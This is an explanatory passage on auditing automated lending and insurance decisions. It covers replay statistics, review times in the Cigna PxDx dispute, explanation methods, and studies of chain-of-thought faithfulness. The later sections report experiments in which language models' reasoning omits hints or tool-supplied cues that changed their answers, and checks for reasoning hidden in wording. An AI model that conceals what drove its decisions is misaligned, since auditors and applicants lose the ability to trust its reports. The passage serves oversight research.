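When a model's output varies, an auditor can run it many times and count the results. In a variation on the invented loan case, the bank replaces the scoring model with a language model that reads applications and recommends whether to accept them. On 14 September, a search tool gave the model an internal memo about rising defaults among customers with short credit histories, and the model recommended refusal. The auditor wants to know whether the memo affected the recommendation.

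The auditor replays the case 50 times with the memo and 50 times without it, and keeps everything else the same. The model recommends refusal in 40 of the runs with the memo, or 80%, and in 22 of the runs without it, or 44%. The difference is 0.36. Its 95% interval is approximately

0.36 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 50) = 0.36 ± 0.18,

or about 0.18 to 0.54. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Under the conditions of the test, the memo makes this system more likely to refuse this application, by somewhere between 18 and 54 percentage points. With 500 runs of each kind and the same percentages, the margin would shrink from 18 points to about 6.

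Ten of the 50 runs with the memo end in a recommendation to accept, even though they use exactly the same context as the applicant's case. The bank would therefore treat two people with identical applications differently about a third of the time (2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.32), which it may find hard to justify whatever the memo's effect.

The comparison can still mislead. Removing the memo also shortens the prompt, so the auditor should repeat the test with an irrelevant memo of similar length in its place. The auditor should also decide which documents to test before seeing any results. If the auditor tested ten documents and none of them mattered, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would appear to matter at the 95% confidence level.

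Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show whether the memo caused this applicant's refusal, because the model might have refused her without it, as it did in 22 of the 50 replays. But the results do limit the probability that her refusal depended on the memo. If the two percentages are exact, 100 runs, each using the same random choices with and without the memo, would produce 80 refusals with it and 44 without it. At least 36 of the 80 refusals must then depend on the memo. At most 56 can, because only 56 runs end in acceptance without it. The probability for her refusal is therefore between 36/80 and 56/80, or 45% and 70%.

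That range would not give a court a clear answer on whether the memo "more likely than not" caused the refusal, and allowing for sampling error would widen it. A recorded seed would help if the bank had also used repeatable software, because the auditor could then reproduce the original run and repeat it without the memo, using the same random numbers. But removing the memo changes the probabilities of the words that those numbers select, and another equally valid method of turning random numbers into words could give a different answer.

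### Auditing the human review

The loan officer spent 19 seconds on the case before confirming the refusal. An auditor can't replay that step, because an officer who sees the case again may remember it or know that somebody has complained. The auditor can learn more by checking how long the officer took across many reviews and how often the officer overrode the system.

A very short review can show that the officer didn't read the file, since nobody can read ten pages in two seconds. A long review is weaker evidence that the officer did read it, because someone can be present without paying attention. The operator in Tempe sat facing the road for the whole trip but spent about a third of the driving time looking down. An auditor could check whether difficult cases take longer than easy ones, as one would expect if the officer were considering them.

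The best-known dispute over review times concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. In March 2023 two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it. If the test or treatment wasn't on the list for that diagnosis, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50.

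If that account of batches is right, a doctor might have studied a few claims in a batch and ignored the rest, so the average of 1.2 seconds doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. An auditor would need the time spent on each batch, its size and a record of which claims the doctor opened.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied to ProPublica that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays but don't prevent care. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company as saying that only "a small subset" of services goes through PxDx.

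The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) summarises each side's case in the lawsuit that followed. Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second average, and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. The plaintiffs say that the doctors rubber-stamped the algorithm's results and that California law requires a licensed physician to decide whether treatment is medically necessary.

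The two sides partly disagree about what a review is for. Checking a code against a written policy can take very little time, but deciding whether a particular patient needed a test can require reading the medical record. One patient in the ProPublica article, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The case shows what a check of the codes could miss, but not how often the system was wrong.

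The most important decision may have been Cigna's earlier choice of what to put on the list. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve damage test without review, and it considered adding the test to the list. A company presentation estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. To explain a later denial of that test, an auditor would need the reasons for adding it as well as the doctor's signature, just as the loan case requires the approval of the new cut-off.

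### Where the Cigna case stands

The lawsuit, filed in a federal court in California in 2023, also shows how much patients depend on the insurer's records. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge accepted Cigna's argument, supported by an affidavit, that three plaintiffs couldn't claim that PxDx had been used to deny their treatment. If their denial letters had named the process behind the decision, patients would have known before they sued whether PxDx was used.

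The same ruling of 31 March 2025 dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim, for benefits under federal law, but let two other claims proceed, one for breach of fiduciary duty and one under California's unfair competition law. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a larger class of patients. The California court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

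### What an override rate means

None of the published figures show how often Cigna's doctors disagreed with PxDx. ProPublica found lists of how many cases each doctor had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. Appeals are a poor substitute, because one Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave the other 95% of denials unreviewed.

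A low override rate may mean that the officer is approving everything without thought, or that the system is rarely wrong. To tell which, an auditor needs an independent estimate of how often the system errs.

Suppose the loan officer overrides 10 of 2,000 recommended refusals, or 0.5%. Experienced colleagues reassess a random 200 of the 2,000 from the full files, without seeing the system's recommendation or the officer's decision, and find 12 wrong recommendations. That suggests about 120 errors among the 2,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 200. Even if all 10 overrides were correct, the officer caught only about one error in 12, or one in seven if there were only 70 errors. If the colleagues had found no errors in a large sample, the same override rate would be no cause for concern.

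The bank could also add test cases with known errors to the officer's queue, as long as no real customer receives a letter as a result. The auditor should check that the officer's screen shows enough information to reveal each error. In the applicant's case, the screen didn't include the bureau's file, so even an hour of careful review wouldn't have uncovered the repaid car loan.

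## Testing explanations given as factors or counterfactuals

In the loan case, the applicant has a letter giving two reasons, and the bank has the list of points the letter was based on. An auditor who can query the scoring model can test both against it after establishing what each number means.

### What a factor list measures

A *feature attribution* divides a model's output among its inputs. The bank's list subtracts 31 points for existing debt from an average score of 604. When the auditor deleted the repaid car loan in the replay, the score rose by only 25 points. Both figures can be right, because the 31 points compare the applicant with an average applicant, while the 25 points compare her recorded file with her corrected one, which still includes a card balance.

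If the deductions are additive, she would have lost 6 points for debt instead of 31 with the corrected file. The original list could therefore be faithful to the model even though it included a debt that didn't exist. An attribution describes how the model used its inputs, so someone has to check separately whether those inputs were true.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studied six of the methods that produce such lists. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It adds the factors to a baseline in different orders and averages how much each one changes the output. Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate how fast the output changes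 as each input changes.

### How two methods rank the same factors differently

Suppose an invented model uses only debt, *d*, and credit history, *h*, each on a scale from 0 (best) to 10 (worst):

score = 650 − *d*² − 6*h*.

An applicant has 4 on both scales, so her score is 650 − 16 − 24 = 610. The cut-off is 617.

| Change to one factor | Points gained from debt | Points gained from credit history | Ranked first |
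|---|---|---|---|
| Improve it by one step | 7 | 6 | Debt |
| Replace it with a typical applicant's value (1 for each) | 15 | 18 | Credit history |
| Replace it with a typical accepted applicant's value (0 for debt, 2 for history) | 16 | 12 | Debt |

The first row is close to what LIME and the gradient methods measure, because they are based on small changes around the application. The second row is what SHAP would report with a typical applicant as the baseline. The third is what SHAP would report with another baseline, and the order switches back.

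All three rows are accurate. The second explains why she scored below most people. The first is more useful if she wants to reapply, since a one-step improvement in debt takes her to 617, while a one-step improvement in credit history leaves her at 616. A letter that put credit history first would be accurate, but it could lead her to work on the wrong factor.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought the raw numbers weren't comparable between methods. They looked instead at which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each had a positive or negative effect. One person routinely checked whether salary mattered more than credit score in loan approvals.

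Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top *k* factors that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that are also in the same position in both. In the table above, the first two rows have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of 0.

They then compared the six methods on real data. The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features, than on data about 4,937 American defendants, with seven, perhaps because more features can be ranked in more ways. Disagreement over neural networks was similar to, or stronger than, disagreement over a simpler statistical model. With a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations, in 86% of their responses they either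 used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

Krishna and colleagues reasonably worry that practitioners may rely on misleading explanations. But disagreement between two explanations doesn't prove that either is wrong, because the methods may measure different things, as they do in the two-factor model.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove they are accurate either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This may spare users some confusion, but an auditor should know if the bank trained its model this way, because agreement between two methods would then be weaker evidence that both are right.

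Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, examine cases where the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. They argue that no single "ground truth" explanation exists, even within the limited world the model represents. A lender that expects a dispute can therefore choose, or even manipulate, an explanation to leave the applicant little to contest.

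Their argument is strongest against rankings. Some narrower questions, such as whether the model would accept the same application without the car loan, have definite answers. An auditor who can query the model should start with those.

### Reason codes in American credit refusals

If the bank were American, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, would require it to tell the applicant its principal reasons. Lenders often do this with *reason codes*, standard phrases matched to the factors that counted most against the applicant. Regulation B's sample form lists 23 reasons and leaves room for one more, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

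Matching factors to codes can itself introduce errors. Several inputs may share one code, and an input without its own code may be given the closest one. A code such as "high existing debt" also leaves out the €11,200 car loan, which would have shown the applicant what was wrong.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that they must give specific reasons even if they can't interpret their own model, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains. In Circular 2023-03, quoted in NASCUS's *Oct. 6*, the CFPB said lenders may not rely on the checklist if its reasons "do not specifically and accurately indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal.

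The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. The withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, calls the step "not necessarily final" but says the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The statute didn't change, and NCLC, a consumer law organisation, points out that lenders who break it still risk private lawsuits, in which lawyers can cite the old guidance for its reasoning.

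Andrew Liput, who runs a company that sells fraud-prevention tools, reports that the CFPB restated the duty in a "Circular 2026-03" dated 5 May 2026. His column, Liput (2026), *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes this circular in terms very close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so lenders should confirm the reference with the CFPB before relying on it.

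A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three amendments, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. The most important one for an auditor removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that harmed a protected group. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new official comment, which covers neutral criteria only where they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

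Suppose an attribution shows that a postcode lowers applicants' scores by 12 points, and most people in that postcode belong to one ethnic group. Under the amended regulation, the auditor would also need evidence of intention, which is more likely to be in the record of why the bank adopted the factor than in anything computed from the model.

State law may still go further. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to such protections, while the Federal Trade Commission has joined the CFPB in dropping them. Colorado has adopted AI rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

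Outsiders will also find it harder to compare lenders. KPMG notes that the CFPB's 2026 rule on small-business lending data no longer requires lenders to report "denial reasons."

### Testing a counterfactual

A counterfactual avoids the problem of ranking because it describes a different application and its result. If the bank tells the applicant that it would have accepted her with €2,300 of debt, the auditor can check this with one query to the recorded model, as in the earlier replay.

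People often also take a counterfactual to mean that no smaller change would have been enough. To test that, the auditor tries smaller reductions and, in this invented case, finds that the score reaches 560 once her total debt falls to €4,900. The bank's statement was true, but it made the necessary change look larger than it was.

Finding the smallest change is harder when several factors can change at once. The auditor has to decide whether €1,000 of debt is a bigger change than one more year of credit history, and the answer can depend on the scale used. The smallest change may also be useless to the applicant if it requires being younger, for example, rather than paying off a card.

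A true counterfactual about debt also doesn't rule out other causes. If the model also deducted points for her age, the bank's statement would still be correct, and the deduction could go unnoticed in the 8 points the bank lists as deducted for "everything else".

### Why nobody can check one explanation alone

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that a person who receives a single decision and explanation from a remote service can't tell whether the service used a forbidden factor. They compare the service to a nightclub doorman who turns someone away because of their skin colour but says it was because of their shoes.

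An input *x* consists of legitimate features *x*ₗ, such as debt, and forbidden ones *x*_d, such as age. A rule is *legitimate* if changing *x*_d never changes its decision. An applicant can check that the explanation fits her own details and the decision she received, but she can't see how the service treats anyone else.

The proof relies on the fact that, for any application and any decision, some legitimate rule gives that decision. Half of all legitimate rules do, because each one has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two gives the decision she received. Her letter is therefore consistent with a legitimate rule, whether or not the bank used one.

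A second applicant can change this. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an *incoherent pair* if they have identical legitimate features but receive different decisions. No legitimate rule could produce such a pair. Conversely, if no incoherent pair exists among all possible inputs, the forbidden features never affect a decision. An auditor could therefore determine whether they do by testing every possible input, but there are usually far too many.

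To estimate the effort required in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data. They took 50 real applicants at a time and swapped the forbidden features among them. Changing all four features altered 4.25% of decisions on average, while changing only the one that combined sex and marital status altered 0.27%.

They calculate that a tester who wants 99% confidence would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.01 with the average rates gives lower numbers, about 110 and 1,700. But the rates varied widely between the 30 networks, and a tester would need more pairs for a network with a below-average rate.

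One incoherent pair proves that the service used a forbidden feature, but finding none only makes frequent use unlikely. A service can also limit how many queries one person can send. Applicants could pool their letters instead, but few of them will have the same income, debts and credit history.

### When each explanation covers few people

Le Merrer and Trédan looked for forbidden features. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider the more basic test of whether explanations match the model's decisions at all.

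Here, a *local explanation* of a decision consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should hold there. For example, a bank might say "the model refuses applicants with €10,000 to €15,000 of debt and less than three years of credit history". The explanation's *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. If the model accepts 4 of every 100 such applicants, the loss is 4%. The auditor sets a threshold, say 5%, and wants to estimate how many of the bank's explanations have a loss at or above it.

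The auditor in this setting receives a random sample of applicants with the model's decisions and explanations, and can't choose whom to test. A consumer group might get such a sample if customers sent in their letters. The important quantity is *locality*, λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains.

For an auditor who wants an accuracy of ε, the main theorem says that there are models and explanations for which a sample of

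*n* ≤ *c*₀ / (ε λ^(1 − *c*₁ε))

applicants gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. When ε is small, the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

The proof constructs two groups of models with the same explanations. About half of the explanations are bad in one group, and slightly more are bad in the other. An auditor who sees too few applicants from any one region learns nothing about which group the model belongs to. The ranges of acceptable answers for the two groups don't overlap, so whatever the auditor reports will be wrong for at least one group.

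Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also show that a large enough sample works. The auditor splits it in two, takes the explanations from one half and tests each on the applicants from the other half who fall inside that explanation's region. The sample must again be proportional to 1/λ, so locality does determine how large a sample the auditor needs.

Regions shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose each region covers half the population on every feature, and the features are independent. With two features, a region contains a quarter of all applicants. With 24, the number in Le Merrer and Trédan's credit data, it contains one in 16.8 million. A lender that handles 1,000 applications a day would see an applicant from a given region about once every 46 years.

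Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which small regions are unavoidable. The data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. Any straight-line rule for a point on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers at most 3^(1 − *d*) of the data.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations in typical high-dimensional settings. The theorem supports this for small regions, but it describes hard cases and doesn't rule out every audit. They acknowledge that the Anchors method looks for large regions and can be auditable on tables with few columns. SHAP falls outside their definition because it has no clear region or local rule, so the theorem wouldn't apply directly if the bank used SHAP to compute its list.

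The limit also comes from the auditor's access. An auditor who can query the model can make up 500 applications inside one region instead of waiting for real ones, but the invented applicants may not resemble the people who apply.

### How honest explanations speed up an audit

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives the auditor that power to choose inputs. It also assumes that the provider answers truthfully and that the auditor knows the model's type. The auditor wants to know whether one feature, such as sex, ever changes a decision.

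Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting its effect. The table shows how explanations change the worst case.

| What the provider returns | Type of model | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | Any | About (1/ε) log(1/δ) pairs, where ε is the share of pairs affected and δ the risk of missing them |
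| Decision and nearest counterfactual | Linear | 1 |
| Decision and anchor | Linear | About *d* log(1/ε) for *d* features, no better than learning the model from decisions alone |
| Decision and path through the tree | Decision tree | Proportional to the number of branching points and end points |

The counterfactual result holds because a linear model separates acceptances from refusals with a flat boundary, and the shortest path to that boundary is perpendicular to it. This path changes every feature the model uses and no others. If the nearest accepted application differs from the refused one in debt and credit history but not in sex, then the model gives sex no weight.

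An *anchor* is a region in which the model nearly always gives the same decision. In the worst case, an anchor gives the auditor almost no new information, because all the extra points may lie far from the decision boundary. Typical anchors did better in experiments, and on one census dataset they more than halved the number of queries.

For decision trees, the explanation is the series of tests that led to the decision. On data about credit card defaults, the auditor needed an average of 17 queries to find that a moderately deep tree used sex as a factor; with random testing, the average was 176. For the deepest tree, the averages were 54 and 905.

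These savings are smaller in the loan case than they might appear, because the auditor can see the bank's score as well as the decision. If the model were linear, changing one feature and comparing the scores would give the answer in two queries. If it isn't linear, the one-query result no longer applies.

### The cost of checking that they are honest

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg drop Yadav and colleagues' assumption of honesty. Together, the two papers show that explanations can greatly reduce the work of an audit if the auditor has grounds to trust them, but that establishing those grounds may take more work than the explanations save.

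Yadav and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about anchors. Suppose the bank states that 98% of applications in a region get the same decision, and the auditor wants to check this to within one percentage point. The formula they use, which holds for any true figure, requires about 18,400 sampled applications for 95% confidence. If the true figure is close to 98%, about 750 would be enough, but only for a single anchor. If the provider is likely to lie, Yadav and colleagues recommend ignoring the anchors and testing random pairs.

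An auditor can check with one query whether a counterfactual's altered application passes, but confirming that no closer one would pass can be computationally hard for some types of model. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling applications that are closer to the original than the counterfactual is, and repeating the search whenever one passes. This can show that the counterfactual is not the closest passing application, but it may miss the nearest one.

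Queries alone can't help if the provider answers them all from a different model. The auditor needs something fixed beforehand to compare the answers with, such as old decisions that the model should reproduce or the bank's earlier commitment to its scoring model.

Both *XAudit* and *The Bouncer Problem* consider cryptography as a possible aid. The proof systems that appeared in 2026 were built for language models, but the same idea could let a bank prove that its committed scoring model refuses the recorded application and accepts the altered one, without handing over the model. The applicant could then rely on the counterfactual, though she still wouldn't know whether it was the nearest one or whether her age had also counted against her. Such a proof is more useful now because the European court suggested in 2025 that counterfactuals may be enough to explain a credit decision.

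### Checks and the access they need

An auditor can start with the record and move on to the model only for what the record can't settle.

| Check | In the invented loan case | Access needed | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the letter with the factor list and add up the points | Same two factors in a different order; 604 − 31 − 24 − 8 = 541 | Decision record | Whether the model really weighed the factors this way |
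| Check the facts behind each factor | She repaid the car loan in April | Her own papers, or the lender's records | Whether the fact affected the decision |
| Change a factor the bank named | Without the car loan, the score is 566 | Queries to the recorded model version | Whether unnamed factors also mattered |
| Change a factor the bank didn't name | Resubmit the application with a different age | Queries to the recorded model version | Whether another input stands in for age |
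| Submit the counterfactual, then try smaller changes | She passes with €2,300 of debt, and also with €4,900 | Queries to the recorded model version | Whether a smaller combined change would do |
| Recalculate the attribution, then try another method | The bank's method should give −31 and −24 again | Queries and the bank's comparison data; the model's internals for gradient methods | Which comparison the letter should use |
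| Look for similar applicants with different outcomes | Same finances, different ages | Many decision records, or queries | Whether rarer cases exist |
| Find out why the bank uses a factor | The reasons for including postcodes | Design documents and staff interviews | Whether the documents give the real reasons |

To recalculate an attribution, the auditor needs to know the method, its version and the group used to calculate the average of 604. LIME and some versions of SHAP sample at random, so the bank should also record the number of samples and the seed. The auditor should decide which comparison the letter ought to use before trying a second method, because with three rankings to choose from, it would be easy to find one that supports the letter.

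## Testing reasons written by a language model

An auditor can recalculate the bank's list of points because a formula produced it, but no formula produces the reasons a language model writes. In the earlier variation on the loan case, a language model recommended refusal in 80% of replays with a memo about defaults among customers with short credit histories, and in 44% without it. If the bank also asks this model for its reasons, the auditor has to find out whether those reasons include what affected the recommendation.

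### Rationale, chain of thought and summary

A *rationale* is the explanation a model gives alongside its answer or after it. If a model refuses a loan application, its rationale might be "Existing debts are too high for the loan requested." The model may already have decided to refuse the loan before writing this.

A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and the chain of thought can affect the answer because the model reads its own earlier words as it chooses the next ones. In this case, the chain of thought might contain the sentence "The memo says short histories are defaulting more often, which points towards refusal."

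Many providers show a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI do this for programmers who use their models, and that a cheaper, less capable model typically writes the summary. In its comparison of Claude models, the full reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. One summary of the work on a mathematics problem covered only the closing remarks about how to format the answer.

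A summary in the loan case might read "Assessed income, debts and credit history." If the auditor mistook it for the chain of thought, they might wrongly conclude that the model never considered the memo, because the summary left it out. The bank should label each text it stores and ask its supplier whether the full chain of thought still exists.

### Planting a hint

The standard test adds an influence to the input and checks whether the model's text mentions it. Suppose the auditor takes 200 old applications and runs each one twice, first unchanged and then with the note "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one." Without the note, the model accepts 150 applications and refuses 50. With it, 60 of the 150 acceptances become refusals. In 24 of those 60 cases, the chain of thought states that the manager's opinion counted. The rate is

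cases where the hint changed the answer and the text says so / all cases where the hint changed the answer = 24/60 = 40%.

The auditor has to leave out the other 140 cases. In 90 of them, the model accepted the application both times, so a text that never mentions the manager may be accurate. In the remaining 50, it refused both times, and the auditor can't tell whether the note contributed. Counting all 200 cases would give a rate of 12% if none of those 140 texts cited the manager and 82% if all of them did. Neither figure would measure how often the texts cited the manager in the 60 cases where the note made a difference.

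Chance can also distort the result, because a language model's recommendations vary between runs. To measure this, the auditor runs the 150 accepted applications again without the note. If 15 of them end in refusal, about 15 of the 60 changes probably had nothing to do with the manager, and an accurate explanation of those changes would not need to mention him. The rate among the other 45 could be as high as 24/45, or 53%.

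### What the hint experiments found

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin et al. added biasing features to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority or always putting the right answer in the same position in the examples. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention these features.

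*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

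Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as an influence only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of the chains of thought in these cases as relying on the hint, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

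Young also used a second method. It searched each text for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only texts without a match to a panel of three other models. The two methods often disagreed.

| Hint | Cases where it changed the answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
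| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The definition matters for the professor hint because a model that writes "The professor said C, but let me work it out" passes the phrase search, even if it then gives unrelated reasons for choosing C. An auditor should decide in advance whether a mention is enough or the text must say that the hint affected the answer, and should read a sample by hand. The panel also received at most 4,000 characters of each chain, or roughly 1,000 tokens, while half the chains from one model were longer than 3,800 tokens.

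The rates depend on the test as much as on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Young also ran each question without a hint only once. The temperature was set to zero, but that doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, so a few answers that seemed to change because of the hint may have changed by chance. A bank shouldn't quote a published rate as though it applied to its own system.

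Results from misleading hints also may not carry over to information meant to help the model, which is most of what a lending model receives. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The final answer usually contains much less than the chain of thought. A keyword search in Young's study found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) focuses on this difference. Young interprets it as models suppressing what they had recognised, although a multiple-choice answer also leaves little room for explanation. Either way, a bank that keeps the letter and discards the chain of thought loses the text more likely to mention the memo.

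### Whether the answer depends on the chain of thought

A chain of thought can mention every influence on the answer and still play no part in producing it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changed. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

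The first test was to cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and ask the model for an answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with the complete text, the reasoning is probably *post hoc*, meaning that the model produced it after the conclusion was certain. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

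The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's chain of thought. One problem stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model continued from the error, calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so it was evidently using the text. This test ranked the eight sets of questions in almost the same order as the first test did.

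Two further tests looked for reasoning that a reader couldn't see. The researchers replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots to check whether extra computing time alone helped the model, and accuracy didn't improve. They then reworded the chain of thought to check whether the model had hidden information in its choice of words, and performance stayed about the same. So for this model, the benefit of the chain of thought seemed to come from what the text said.

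The amount of post hoc reasoning varied greatly by task and had little to do with how much the chain of thought improved accuracy. Smaller models often produced more faithful reasoning than larger ones, perhaps because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down relies less on the text. A model may be able to decide to refuse a loan without written reasoning. To test this, the auditor could replay the decision 50 times, cutting the chain of thought after its first sentence each time, provided the supplier's service accepts edited text. If the model still recommended refusal in 40 of the replays, the later sentences probably made little difference.

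Lanham and colleagues don't treat any of these tests as proof. Post hoc reasoning can still describe the real grounds for an answer, and a chain of thought that affects the answer can still omit something important.

### When the influence comes from a document

In most hint experiments, the hint is part of the user's question, but the bank's model receives the memo and the credit bureau's file through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters on 15 models with public weights, including several of the largest released in 2026.

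Each test asked about a debatable subject, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included a cue to the user's own views. The same wording appeared in either the user's message or a tool result. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views ("explicit") or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them ("implicit"). Like the auditor in the loan example, the researchers counted only cases that could be informative, which here meant those where the same model took no firm position without the cue.

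They also required more than a mention. The chain of thought had to record a decision to adapt the answer to the user's views. They defined three rates:

- The *cue-following rate* (CFR) is the share of all answers that agree with the cue.
- The *verbalized commitment rate* (VCR) is the share of those agreeing answers whose chain of thought records the decision.
- The *unverbalized adoption rate* (UAR) is the share of all answers that agree with the cue without any such record, so UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR).

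If 50 of 100 answers agree with the cue and 20 of those 50 record the decision, the VCR is 0.4 and the UAR is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The UAR is the most useful rate to an auditor because it also reflects how often the cue influences the answer. One model rarely recorded its decision when cues came from tools, but it also rarely followed those cues, so its UAR for them was low.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when it was implicit. Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Implicit cues were slightly harder for the models to interpret, but this didn't fully explain why the models recorded those decisions less often.

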